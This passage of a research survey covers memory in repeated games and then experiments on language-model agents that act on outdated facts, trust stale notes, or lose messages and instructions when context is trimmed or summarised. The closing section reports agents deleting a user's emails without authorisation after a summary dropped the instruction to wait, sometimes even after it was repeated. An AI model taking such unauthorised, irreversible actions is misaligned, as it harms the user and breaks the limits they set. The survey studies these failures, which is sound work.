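This doesn't make extortion a good general strategy. Shulman describes a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin in which a milder version, which demanded twice the opponent's gain, won more matches than any other strategy except constant defection but came second to last in total points. An opponent can also refuse the demand by defecting, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that X will offer better terms. Shulman points out that such a player could be described as having a single strategy with a very long memory that imitates different short-memory strategies for a while. Refusal can succeed only if X is willing to change strategy, and the memory theorem assumes that X is not.

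### When remembering more does help

A longer memory gives Y no advantage if Y already knows which fixed strategy X is using. Press and Dyson's claim that "Longer memory will not give Y any advantage" is too broad, because the shorter-memory strategy that replaces Y's depends on how often each older history occurs, which depends on X. In the table, the 2/3 is correct only against a fair coin. If X cooperated 20% of the time, it should be 5/9. A player who kept using 2/3 would then cooperate in 43% of rounds, while tit for two tats would cooperate in 36%.

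Memory can therefore help a player find out what kind of opponent it faces. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the choices agree and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the matcher faces an opponent who plays either heads or tails 70% of the time, but doesn't know which. Copying the opponent's last move succeeds in 58% of rounds. Playing the most common of the last three moves succeeds in 61%, and the most common of the last eleven in 67%. A matcher who knew the opponent's bias could succeed in 70% without any memory.

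The theorem still holds for each opponent separately. The three-round rule gives the same results as choosing heads at random 78.4% of the time against the player who favours heads, and 21.6% of the time against the other player, so no single memoryless strategy can match it against both.

Work on bounded recall asks how much more a player must remember to gain from this kind of detection. The original result is in Lehrer's *Repeated games with stationary bounded recall strategies* (1988). It concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players may choose their strategies at random before the game starts, but each strategy is deterministic, so they can't toss coins as they play. As Ben-Porath (1991) states the result in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, let one player recall $n$ rounds and the other $Q(n)$ rounds, where $Q(n)$ is at least $n$. If

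$$\frac{\ln Q(n)}{n}\to 0$$

as $n$ grows, the value of the repeated game approaches that of the single game, and the advantage of the longer memory vanishes.

To keep an advantage over a player who recalls $n$ rounds, an opponent's memory thus has to grow exponentially in $n$, so recalling $n^2$ or even $n^{10}$ rounds isn't enough. If the numbers are large enough for the limit to be a good guide, a player who recalls 400 rounds has little advantage over one who recalls 20. This is roughly because a player who recalls only its own last 20 moves can still follow a fixed sequence of about a million moves before repeating it. An opponent who doesn't know which sequence the player chose, and who sees 400 moves of it at a time, has very little information for predicting the next move.

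Ben-Porath proved a similar result for players represented as machines with a limited number of internal states, and also showed that a machine sufficiently larger than its opponent can contain a plan for every possible machine of the opponent's size. It watches the opponent's moves until it has identified which machine it is playing, then uses the best reply. In matching pennies, it would eventually win every round. But there are about $10^{23}$ ways to fill in the moves and transitions of a ten-state machine for that game, so the larger machine would have to be enormous. If players could toss coins during the game, as Press and Dyson allow, a player with no memory could stop the larger machine from winning every round by choosing heads or tails at random each time.

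A player with bounded recall can use only the most recent rounds, but a machine with a few states can store one old event indefinitely. Ben-Porath notes that some simple strategies would therefore require infinite recall.

*Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* considers games with three or more players, in which some jointly punish another whose recall is limited. A longer memory may also let the punishers coordinate their moves in a way that the target can't predict, presumably by basing them on rounds that the target has forgotten. The amount of such coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the punishers' recall to the target's.

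### When both players adjust

In all these results, players choose a strategy and keep it. In *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium in Learning* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023), both players instead learn by repeatedly making small changes to their strategies that raise their own average payoff. The main case is a two-action zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which one player remembers the last round and the other remembers nothing.

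If neither player has a memory, their strategies circle around the equilibrium, in which both choose heads half the time. If both remember one round, their strategies move away from it. If their memories are unequal, the strategies converge on it. The player with the memory learns to exploit any bias in the other's choices, which leads the other player to remove it.

The simplest example is a matcher who copies the opponent's last move. If the opponent chooses heads with probability $y$, the matcher wins an average of $(2y-1)^2$ points per round. This is 0.16 when $y=0.7$ and zero when $y=0.5$, so the opponent learns to play 50–50. The matcher then gets the same average payoff as in the equilibrium without memory, but its memory caused the learning to settle at 50–50.

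Fujimoto and colleagues proved convergence only when one player remembers one round and the other remembers none, and only for strategies that start close enough to a stable equilibrium. They also observed convergence in simulations with memories of two rounds against zero and two against one, and in games with three or four actions. These results do not necessarily apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain from cooperation and can learn more than one possible outcome.

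A simulation of the prisoner's dilemma itself produced a stranger result, in which the player with the shorter memory did better. Lipowski, Gontarek and Ausloos (2008), in *Statistical mechanics approach to a reinforcement learning model with memory*, gave each player a record of the opponent's last $l$ moves. A player whose record contains $n$ acts of cooperation cooperates with probability

$$p=1-e^{-bn/l},$$

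where $b$ sets how strongly the player responds. When they matched a memory of 5 against a memory of 10 and averaged 100,000 runs, the player with the shorter memory sometimes earned less at first but later earned more. When both players had the same memory, longer memories gave higher payoffs.

With these payoffs, the difference between the players' average scores is always five times the difference between their rates of cooperation, so the player with the shorter memory must have earned more by cooperating less. The shape of the response rule helps to explain why. The curve flattens as $n/l$ rises, so a record with unusually little cooperation lowers $p$ by more than a record with unusually high cooperation raises it. Short records fluctuate more, which lowers the average $p$ further. If each remembered move is cooperative with probability 0.3, as at the start of the simulations, and $b=1.5$,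 the player who remembers five rounds cooperates 33.3% of the time and the one who remembers ten cooperates 34.7% of the time. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for the early rounds, in which the player with the shorter memory earned less. A short record also changes faster, so that player probably follows rises and falls in cooperation sooner.

The result is consistent with Press and Dyson's theorem, which compares two strategies for the same player and doesn't imply that both players will score the same. The theorem also concerns the long run, when this game has no winner. Once both records contain only defections, $p$ is zero for both players and they defect forever, earning 1 each. The player with the shorter memory has an advantage only before that point, and the advantage depends on a response rule that neither player can change. Lipowski and colleagues conclude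 that a short memory is better in asymmetric games, but a single pairing of 5 against 10 is weak evidence for this, and they note that the outcome depends on the opponent, the number of rounds and the initial contents of the memories.

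## Experiments in which a fact changes after an agent has read it

Liu and colleagues staged a case to show the fault that their program, Concord, repairs. A shop agent read a file that set the threshold for free shipping at 100. The threshold was later lowered to 50, but the agent still relied on the old figure and refused free shipping on an order of 60. Reading the file again would have prevented the mistake, but nothing in the agent's context gave it a reason to do so.

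### Forty questions with a change in the middle

To compare ways of preventing such mistakes, Liu and colleagues built 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each need facts from more than one document. They saved the documents as files and falsified one or more of the facts behind each answer, such as a year or a name. The agent could search the files, open them and submit an answer. After the agent read a falsified passage, a script restored the original text. The files were then correct, but the agent's context still held the false version. They marked the answers against the original facts.

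The experiment compared four ways of handling the change. The simplest left the agent's history untouched. The second added a one-line alert to the next tool result, naming the file that had changed but not what had changed in it. The third was stricter. It gave the agent a tool that showed the old and new wording together (a diff), and blocked its answer until it had viewed the latest diff. The fourth, Concord, had software repair the history. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40 for three models.

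| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched history | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Required diff | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| No change during the task | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

Liu and colleagues examined GLM's runs in detail and found that, with an untouched history, it typically formed an answer from the false passage and kept it after the script restored the file. The alert helped when it led the agent to look again. GLM was right in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it reopened a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the 22 in which it did not. GLM chose when to reopen a file, so those 18 tasks may have been easier in some other way, but the gap is large.

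Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the diff, and 9% fewer than leaving the history unchanged. Its accuracy advantage over the diff was much smaller for DeepSeek (40 against 38) than for GLM (40 against 31). The main drawback of the diff was the extra work, with GLM calling the tool at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks.

### How Concord repairs a context

Concord first registers each tool result as it enters the context. It records the result's source file and lines, its place in the context, and a hash, a code computed from the file's contents that changes when they do. For each file, it also indexes every result that depends on it, including results in other agents' contexts.

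The next step, invalidation, begins when somebody changes a file with the agents' editing tool. Concord computes a new hash and looks up the results that came from that file. Concord's design allows it to ignore edits outside the lines an agent read.

Concord then repairs the results that no longer match. It finds the same passage in the new file and compares the two versions. If the change is small, it replaces the old wording with the new. A change counts as small if the passage has the same number of tokens and at most a fifth of them differ (at most two in a very short passage), or if the two versions have a similarity score of at least 0.78. After a larger change, Concord leaves the old text out of the next prompt and adds a notice that requires the agent to read the file again. In the shop, only one number changed, so Concord would replace 100 with 50.

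The model's history would then read as if the threshold had always been 50. That is enough to answer the next question correctly. But if the agent had already told a customer that an order of 60 didn't qualify, it would get no notice that this answer was now wrong.

The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. A script acted as the second agent and made its change immediately after the read. Liu and colleagues wrote both the program and the benchmark, and they tested only local files. Concord detected changes made with one editing tool, so it would have missed an edit by any other program. With 40 tasks, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The restored facts were real, so the models may have known some from training, which would have made recovery easier.

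### When both versions are in view

Concord removes the outdated text, while an alert leaves it in place. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm the old text can do even when the new text is next to it. The experiment used FactConsolidation, a part of the MemoryAgentBench test that consists of a numbered list of statements in which later ones replace earlier ones. For example, one statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, so the test counts Kyd as the correct answer.

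For each of 74 questions, Poikarayil and colleagues gave a model the newest statement of a fact and three unrelated statements. They then replaced one of the unrelated statements with an outdated version of the fact. The same instructions in both cases explained that higher-numbered statements were newer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where a model went from right to wrong, it gave the outdated answer.

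In a separate test with ordinary keyword search, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the search returned 512 tokens of statements instead of 64. The results always included the newest statement and, if there was one, the old statement, so the additional text seems to have made an existing conflict harder to resolve.

The old statements in this test often match what a model learned in training, while the new ones are invented. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may therefore be relying more on its training than on the outdated statement. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separating the two effects by reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names.

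*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses real changes, such as a cyclist moving to a new team. It has 892 such facts, and the final results cover 468 of them. A standard search by similarity of meaning put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, because "Sagan rides for Bora" matches a question about Sagan's team as well as the newer statement does. Reordering the top results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of the questions. But the old version was still there, and one of the two models answering the questions did worse than it had with the original search results.

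Murshed also compared two systems that always put the same statement first and differed only in what came after it. When the text showed no dates, removing the old versions raised accuracy by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other. Without dates, a model has little except the order of the results to indicate which version is current, so some of the accuracy lost by keeping old versions was unavoidable.

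### What makes a model trust the old version

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) studied which features of an old note make a model follow it. The study tested four versions of the Qwen3 model, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). In half of the 300 scenarios, the model had only a stored memory to rely on. When that memory was outdated, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but the models, like agent D with the wrong deadline in its summary, had no information that could have shown them the memory was wrong.

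The other 150 scenarios are a better test because their prompts also included the current value from an authoritative source. For example, a calendar entry listed a meeting in Room B, while an old note listed it in Room A. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more trustworthy in steps, partly by giving it a later date.

| Qwen3 model size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a plain outdated note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
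| Followed the most convincing outdated note | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |
| Correct with both versions unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Correct with dates and sources added | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Correct with the old version removed | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To separate the effects of the note's label, date, source and position, one experiment covered all 16 combinations. A later date raised the 8B model's reliance on the note by 56 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the 0.6B model. A difference of one day was enough to produce this effect, and a longer gap added little. An official-sounding source had a much smaller effect, adding 11 to 14 points at every model size. Placing the old note first misled the smallest model more often but the two largest less often. The date effect also appeared in two of Meta's Llama models, those with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but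 was much weaker in one with 1 billion.

The larger models could read the dates accurately, which is probably why a misleading date affected them so strongly. Trusting a note dated a day after the calendar entry is reasonable enough, but a note can be newer than the information in it, as with agent D's late reminder about Friday. A summary that software rewrites every hour could also have a recent date and old information.

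How well the repairs worked also depended on model size. Adding dates and sources was nearly enough for the two larger models, but the smaller ones did well only after the experimenters removed the old version. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it increased their reliance on the old note. All the scenarios used fixed text and offered three possible answers, and the largest model was small by current standards.

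### Changes that nobody announces

In the tests so far, the new version of a fact replaces the old one in nearly the same words, but people often mention a change less directly. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop suggesting cycle routes, even though the user never said they had stopped cycling. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios of this kind within conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

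The assistant had to answer three questions about each scenario. One asked directly whether the old fact still held. Another assumed that it did, for instance by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan for the week, which the assistant could answer well only by taking the change into account.

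Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score among the models that read the history directly, at 55.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Questions that assumed the old fact was still true were by far the hardest. When the two statements were about the same thing, such as where the user lived, Gemini recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but challenged the false assumption in only 30%. It did worse when one change implied another, as with the leg and the cycling, scoring 69% and 14% on the same two kinds of question.

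Some of the inferences are debatable, even though experts reviewed every scenario. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. The user might be travelling, so an assistant that asked whether they had moved would arguably be more useful than one that assumed it.

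Chao and colleagues also tested programs that store and retrieve memories for a model. The best existing program, LightMem, retrieved the new information in 77.5% of cases for the two questions about the old fact, but still gave wrong answers to 99% of the questions that contained a false assumption. The failure began when LightMem stored the memories. It found the related old memory among its top three matches in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

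Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, looks for conflicts when new information arrives. A model decides whether to keep each related memory, replace it, mark it as stale or mark the matter as unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better answers to questions about the old fact. On ordinary requests it scored 32% for direct changes and 43% for implied ones, below Gemini's 71% and 55%. The same team designed the test, so a trial on somebody else's scenarios would be more convincing.

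### Keeping a changing fact in short notes

An agent may also have to revise its notes when a fact it has recorded changes. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested this with 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark based on long chat histories. For each question, a user gives a fact in one session and changes it in another. The model either had all the relevant sessions in its context or read them one at a time and kept only 300 characters of notes.

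With the notes, accuracy fell from 82% to 63% for gpt-4.1-mini, from 91% to 64% for gpt-4.1 and from 92% to 77% for gpt-5.4. Patel then gave gpt-4.1-mini about 48 sessions instead of two for 25 of the questions. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 28%, and stayed at 28% when he allowed notes 24 times as long. With only 25 questions, the test of longer notes could easily have missed a modest improvement.

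Patel attributes these losses to a failure to keep facts current. But he did not compare them with losses of facts that never changed, and 300 characters are so few that a model would lose many of those too. In both of the wrong answers he describes, the model lacked the information it needed. When asked where Rachel had moved to, gpt-5.4 replied that it knew nothing about Rachel. Agent A had no information about the deadline, which had dropped out of its context. The results are better evidence that short notes lose facts than that they preserve outdated ones.

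Patel, who works for a company called Vrin, also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on artificial conversations with changing facts, rewarding it for giving the current value. After training, it answered 13 of the 78 real questions correctly, up from 7. This was a single training run, and Patel does not claim the gain is statistically established.

### Larger models

Larger models were usually better at recognising a change. In Chao and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5 scored 14.6% with 9 billion parameters and 31.3% with 27 billion, while GPT-5.4-nano scored 9.8% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Differences between model families were often greater than those within them. Llama 3.3, for example, scored only 2.6% with 70 billion parameters.

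Model size helped less when information was missing or misleading. gpt-4.1 scored 9 points higher than gpt-4.1-mini with the full conversation, but only 1 point higher with short notes. In Hu and Ramachandran's scenarios, a false date affected larger models more than smaller ones. Clear changes in a complete history are no longer difficult for the leading models, which answered every question correctly in Patel's test using artificial conversations with explicit updates.

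These studies used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better at recognising indirect changes. But better reasoning can't help an agent whose context contains only the old value and no sign that it might be wrong.

### Who has to notice the change

The remedies differ mainly in whether the model, the surrounding software or a fixed rule has to detect that a fact is out of date.

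Keeping only the latest version of each fact is the method that takes the least computation. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) applied this rule to the FactConsolidation benchmark with a program that used no language model. It answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75.0%. For another 67 questions, the benchmark's own rule could not produce the official answer. One of them depended on the capital of India, which the list gave first as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, but the official answer was New Delhi.

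The rule did well because the statements had serial numbers and followed fixed patterns, so the program could easily tell which ones concerned the same fact. This is rarely so easy with ordinary messages. Murshed tested a system that recognised a fact by the full name in it and overwrote the earlier version. When every statement used the full name, the system put the current version first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. A system with a list of all the short forms reached 77.6%.

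Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, also found that choosing the latest version is the easy part. gpt-4o-mini answered 67.2% of FactConsolidation questions correctly when it worked directly from the search results, and 76.0% when it first listed every statement about the fact in question and then picked the newest. Having a program pick the newest statement raised this only to 78.0%. The same method did not help on real chat histories, where it answered 26 of 45 questions correctly, compared with 29 for direct answers.

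A rule based on order also can't establish whether the latest statement is true, and *MemTxn* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own version. *MoM* (2026) describes a case where two reports put an object in different places and nothing shows which is more recent. Keeping only the last report gives the right answer half the time. A system that kept both reports until a later check settled the question was right in 97.9% of 140 trials.

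Software that monitors the source tracks which file each result came from, so it doesn't need to match statements or rely on the model to recognize that a fact may be stale. Concord's results suggest that this is the best remedy for files and databases, provided that the software can detect every change. It is less useful for facts such as a broken leg or a remark in a meeting, which have no file to monitor.

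Even for a file, the correction may arrive after the agent has acted. In the cluster run that Lyu and colleagues recorded, agent B built its trial copy about two seconds before agent A repaired the original service. B's information was still current when B used it, so updating B's context afterwards would not have changed the trial copy. Agent A saw the trial copy in its final check but considered it outside its task. With Lyu and colleagues' software, B would have received a notice of the repair and could have redone the affected work.

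Even a cheap model seldom misjudged Lyu and colleagues' notifications, whereas Liu and colleagues' alert had only a weak effect. Both the tests and the messages differed. Lyu and colleagues asked the agent to check whether the change affected its plan, while Liu and colleagues only named a file. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that a change can also cast doubt on conclusions drawn from the old fact. Its test cases are simple, with six earlier memories and a fixed chain of two dependencies.

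Leaving the model to notice every change is the least reliable option in these experiments, but it may be the only option for indirect changes. A program that searched for contradictory wording found only 18.1% of the conflicts in the test in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026). CUPMem suggests that a model notices changes better when new information arrives than when somebody asks a question much later.

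Up-to-date information doesn't always improve joint work. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents edited the same shared text. The agents damaged the text less often when one of them kept working from an old copy (29.1%) than when all four had the current one (40.6%). The paper's explanation is that the agents with the current text all tried to fix the same step, while the one with the old copy worked on something else. The paper calls this a degenerate case because its system is not meant for several agents writing to one item.

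None of these experiments measures how often agents meet such changes in ordinary use. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports that gpt-4o agents acted on outdated information at rates of 100%, 35% and 1% in three workloads, each run 100 times. The design of the first workload guaranteed an outdated read in every run, while the agents in the third worked in sequence, which nearly eliminated outdated reads.

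## Experiments in which agents drop or summarise earlier messages

An agent can go wrong because its software has removed a message it needs, even if nothing in its context is outdated. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, measured how much this matters when one agent deals with many others at once. They simulated groups of language-model agents and varied the rules by which each agent reads and forgets messages.

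### Twenty meetings at once

In the main task, an organiser agent schedules between 2 and 20 meetings in parallel, each with five invitees who reply based on their private calendars. After two rounds of replies, the experimenters choose one unsettled meeting at random and ask the organiser to propose new times for it. A workable time always exists. They count how often the organiser proposes times that an invitee has already rejected.

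Every rule faced the same decisions, 100 for each setting. With 20 meetings, the results were as follows.

| What the organiser's software keeps | Proposals repeating rejected times |
|---|---|
| The newest messages | 97% |
| Whole conversations, dropping the least recently active | 80% |
| Whole conversations that the model chooses | 58% |
| Everything | about 11% |

The first three rules had the same small memory. Keeping everything was almost as accurate as a control in which the software gave the organiser exactly the conversation it needed, but used 10.5 times as many tokens. With two meetings, the rules barely differed.

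Dropping the oldest messages does so badly because replies about different meetings arrive mixed together. Twenty meetings with five invitees and two rounds produce up to 200 replies. If all the first-round replies arrive before the second-round ones and the memory holds 100, it keeps only the second half of each conversation. The organiser can no longer see which hours people rejected in the first round, so it proposes them again. A memory of the same size that kept whole conversations would hold ten.

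The measured rates fit this account. If the organiser repeats rejected times in 11% of cases when it has the whole conversation and in 97% when it doesn't, and the memory has room for four of the 20 conversations, the overall rate should be $0.2\times 11+0.8\times 97=80\%$. This matches the measured rate for keeping whole conversations. The same calculation implies that the model kept the right conversation about 45% of the time when it chose for itself. It may have discarded settled meetings first, which would have helped because the test had no questions about those.

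The evidence for the ranking of the rules is weaker than the evidence that losing replies does harm. With five meetings of twelve invitees each, keeping whole conversations did worse than dropping the oldest messages. The wording of the instructions also affected the results. In an earlier version, the organiser did worse with the full history than with only the relevant conversation, but the difference disappeared once Sreedhar and colleagues corrected the instructions.

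The memory limits were also tiny, ranging from 375 to 1,500 tokens. That is well under 1% of a million-token window, so a developer with 20 short negotiations could keep everything and pay for the extra input. The 97% figure applies when an agent has far more unfinished business than its memory can hold, which in practice would take much longer conversations or many more of them.

The rule deletes replies without leaving a marker, so the organiser has no sign that any are missing. Its partners can notice more easily. An invitee who rejected Tuesday at ten and receives the same proposal again can tell that something went wrong, provided the invitee's own software kept the rejection.

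### Promises to several organisers

In a second experiment, the agent was the invitee. It received 2 to 20 invitations and had to avoid offering an hour it had already promised to someone else. In every case, it had promised at least one hour and had another free.

When acting as an invitee, the model offered hours it had already promised in 60% to 69% of cases, even with all its earlier replies in view. The organiser had used a full history well, so length alone probably doesn't explain the failure. An organiser needs only one conversation, whereas an invitee has to collect its promises from all of them and compare each with the new request. Keeping a few whole conversations therefore helped the invitee little. The best rule was a promise list, in which the software recorded only the hours promised for each open meeting. With 20 invitations, it reduced conflicts to 28%. This short record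 was more useful than the complete history because the model no longer had to collect the promises itself.

A double promise is harder for partners to detect than a repeated proposal. Each organiser sees only the replies about its own meeting, and those replies look normal. The conflict becomes apparent only if the organisers compare the replies they received or the invitee checks its calendar.

### Letting the recipient choose what to read

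Sreedhar and colleagues present these results as part of a case for changing how messages reach agents. Under push, every message enters the recipient's context in order of arrival. Under pull, messages wait in an inbox outside the context until the recipient's own rules select them. At step $t$, agent $i$ has a queue of waiting messages $Q_i^t$ and a context $K_i^t$. A reading rule $R_i$ selects at most $b$ messages, and a memory rule $M_i$ decides what stays within a limit of $C$ tokens:

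$$A_i^t=R_i(Q_i^t),\quad |A_i^t|\le b,$$

$$K_i^{t+1}=M_i(K_i^t\cup A_i^t),\quad \ell(K_i^{t+1})\le C,$$

where $\ell$ counts tokens. Push is then the special case in which $R_i$ follows the order of arrival and $M_i$ drops the oldest messages.

They conclude that agents that take part in many exchanges at once need to pull in messages themselves. The scheduling results don't quite support this, because those experiments compared rules for what to keep in memory. Software could push every message into an agent's context on arrival and still keep whole conversations or a list of promises. The evidence about how agents read messages comes from other experiments.

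In one experiment, an agent received 32 messages, of which one was relevant, and could read only some of them. Senders could attach a deposit, which they got back only if the recipient read and answered the message. One of the reading rules put messages with deposits first. Eight irrelevant messages also carried deposits.

| Reading rule | Messages read | Found the relevant one | Answered correctly | Tokens |
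|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 32 | 100% | 93% | 740 |
| Paid messages first | 4 | 39% | 68% | 434 |
| Model chooses from one-line descriptions | 4 | 77% | 93% | 1,177 |
| Paid messages first | 16 | 100% | 98% | 371 |
| Model chooses from one-line descriptions | 16 | 96% | 95% | 1,341 |

(An agent that missed the relevant message scored as if it had answered no, which was sometimes correct.)

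When the agent could read only four of the 32 messages, it found the relevant one most often if the model chose which to read. But choosing used more tokens than reading all 32 messages and was equally accurate. It would save tokens only if the messages were much longer than their descriptions. Putting messages with a deposit first was accurate and used few tokens when the agent could read 16, which was enough to include every message with a deposit.

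Deposits help only while unwanted senders are unwilling to pay them. An attacker who paid half the required deposit gained nothing. When an attacker matched the deposit, the agent went back to reading messages in order of arrival, and when an attacker paid double, the agent read no genuine requests.

The largest simulations had 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 agents. A requester had to find ten partners among 24 agents who shared a private interest, while unwanted messages flooded every inbox. Agents that read messages in order of arrival never reached a relevant request. When agents read paid messages first, the requester found about 60% of the 24, whatever the size of the society, and groups formed in roughly half of the societies.

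Both results are less striking than they sound, because the experimenters chose a message volume at which reading in order of arrival would fail. They also kept the number of messages per agent similar as the society grew, so there was little reason to expect size to matter. Agents with identical information shared one answer from the model, so a run with 16,000 agents needed only 6 to 23 model calls. The simulation is better evidence for the simpler point that requests fail if recipients don't read them. No group formed in that case, even when a program told the requester exactly whom to contact.

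Neither agent can detect this loss. The recipient has no indication that the request exists, and the requester can't see the recipient's reading rules, so it can't tell whether the recipient never read the request or read it and ignored it.

### Requests that pass through other agents

Skipped messages do more damage when agents forward requests. Sreedhar and colleagues simulated the agents and their messages but took the pattern of contacts from a real email network with 1,005 members, along with samples of 50 and 250 members. A requester either used a directory to contact the best matches directly or asked four contacts, each of whom could forward the request to two more, for up to four or five steps.

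In the next experiment, half of the agents read paid messages first and the other half read messages in order of arrival, again under heavy unwanted traffic. The table compares the number of partners found in this setup with the number found when every agent read paid messages first. The last column is my own estimate, which assumes that each agent on the path has a one-half chance of reading the request, so the request gets through $h$ steps with probability $0.5^h$.

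| Agents | Direct contact | Forwarded requests | Average steps when forwarded | $0.5^h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 26% | 2.9 | 13% |
| 250 | 53% | 10% | 3.2 | 11% |
| 1,005 | 42% | 5% | 3.7 | 8% |

The estimate is about right for the two larger networks. In the smallest, requests survived more often than estimated, presumably because they could reach the same agent by several routes. Even an agent with a well-designed inbox can therefore miss most requests, because the agents between it and the requester don't read them.

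Sorting messages into folders had the same weakness. Agents that did this found 21% to 26% as many partners by direct contact as agents that could read everything, but only 4% to 10% as many through forwarding. Some of this loss remained even without unwanted messages, because the model often filed genuine requests as junk.

### Clearing old tool results

Much of an agent's context consists of tool results, so developers can often save space without removing any messages. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects.

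The first, observation masking, replaces only the tool results older than the last ten turns with placeholders such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." The second uses a model to summarise 21 turns at a time and keeps the last ten turns word for word. Each table cell shows the share of tasks solved, then the average cost per task in US dollars.

| Model | Keep everything | Masking | Summaries |
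|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, 1.12 | 15.0%, 0.55 | 16.0%, 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, 0.51 | 24.6%, 0.46 | 24.8%, 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, 1.29 | 54.8%, 0.61 | 53.8%, 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, 0.41 | 35.6%, 0.18 | 36.0%, 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, 0.56 | 36.4%, 0.24 | 31.4%, 0.25 |

Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five cases, and summaries were never clearly better at solving tasks. In the last row, however, Gemini with reasoning solved significantly fewer tasks under either method, and the drop was larger with summaries.

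Summaries cost more partly because of the expense of writing them, which made up as much as 7.2% of the total cost. Agents also tended to work for longer with summaries. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop.

The best number of turns to keep depends on the surrounding software. Ten worked for SWE-agent, the program in the main tests. In a 50-task comparison on OpenHands, a similar program that also keeps failed attempts in the history, ten gave much worse results, and masking matched summaries only when the window grew to 58 turns. Masking at first and summarising only after 53 turns cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone, also on 50 tasks.

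With masking, a placeholder shows the agent that a result is missing, and the tool call above it shows how to get the result back. This probably helps explain why such a simple method works so well. But masking does not account for whether a result is still true. The software keeps a recent copy of a file even after the agent has edited the file, and a figure the agent has copied into its reasoning stays after the software removes the result it came from.

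These tests used only one agent. Masking also suits programming tasks, because tool results are long and the agent can usually read the files again. A remark from another agent is short, and the agent can't recover it by repeating a tool call.

*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared ways of retaining earlier messages on LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations spread over many sessions. Searching the stored messages found the one that answered a question in 57.3% of cases. Keeping only the most recent messages or summarising the older ones succeeded in at most 0.5%. Keeping only recent messages was almost certain to fail because the answers lay many sessions back.

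### Instructions that summaries leave out

Lindenbauer and colleagues always kept the original task description, so their agents could not lose the rules in it. Many programs instead replace the whole conversation with a summary, and the agent then sees an earlier instruction only if the summary repeats it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent an inbox and asked it to suggest emails for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to." When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. They ran 100 sessions, using 20 random starting points and five versions of the message. No agent deleted an email before the summary, but agents in 30 sessions did so afterwards.

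In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had omitted the instruction. Agents deleted emails in 37% of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, compared with 8% of the 25 where the summary kept it. Losing the instruction therefore explains most of the violations, but agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions in which the user repeated the instruction after the summary.

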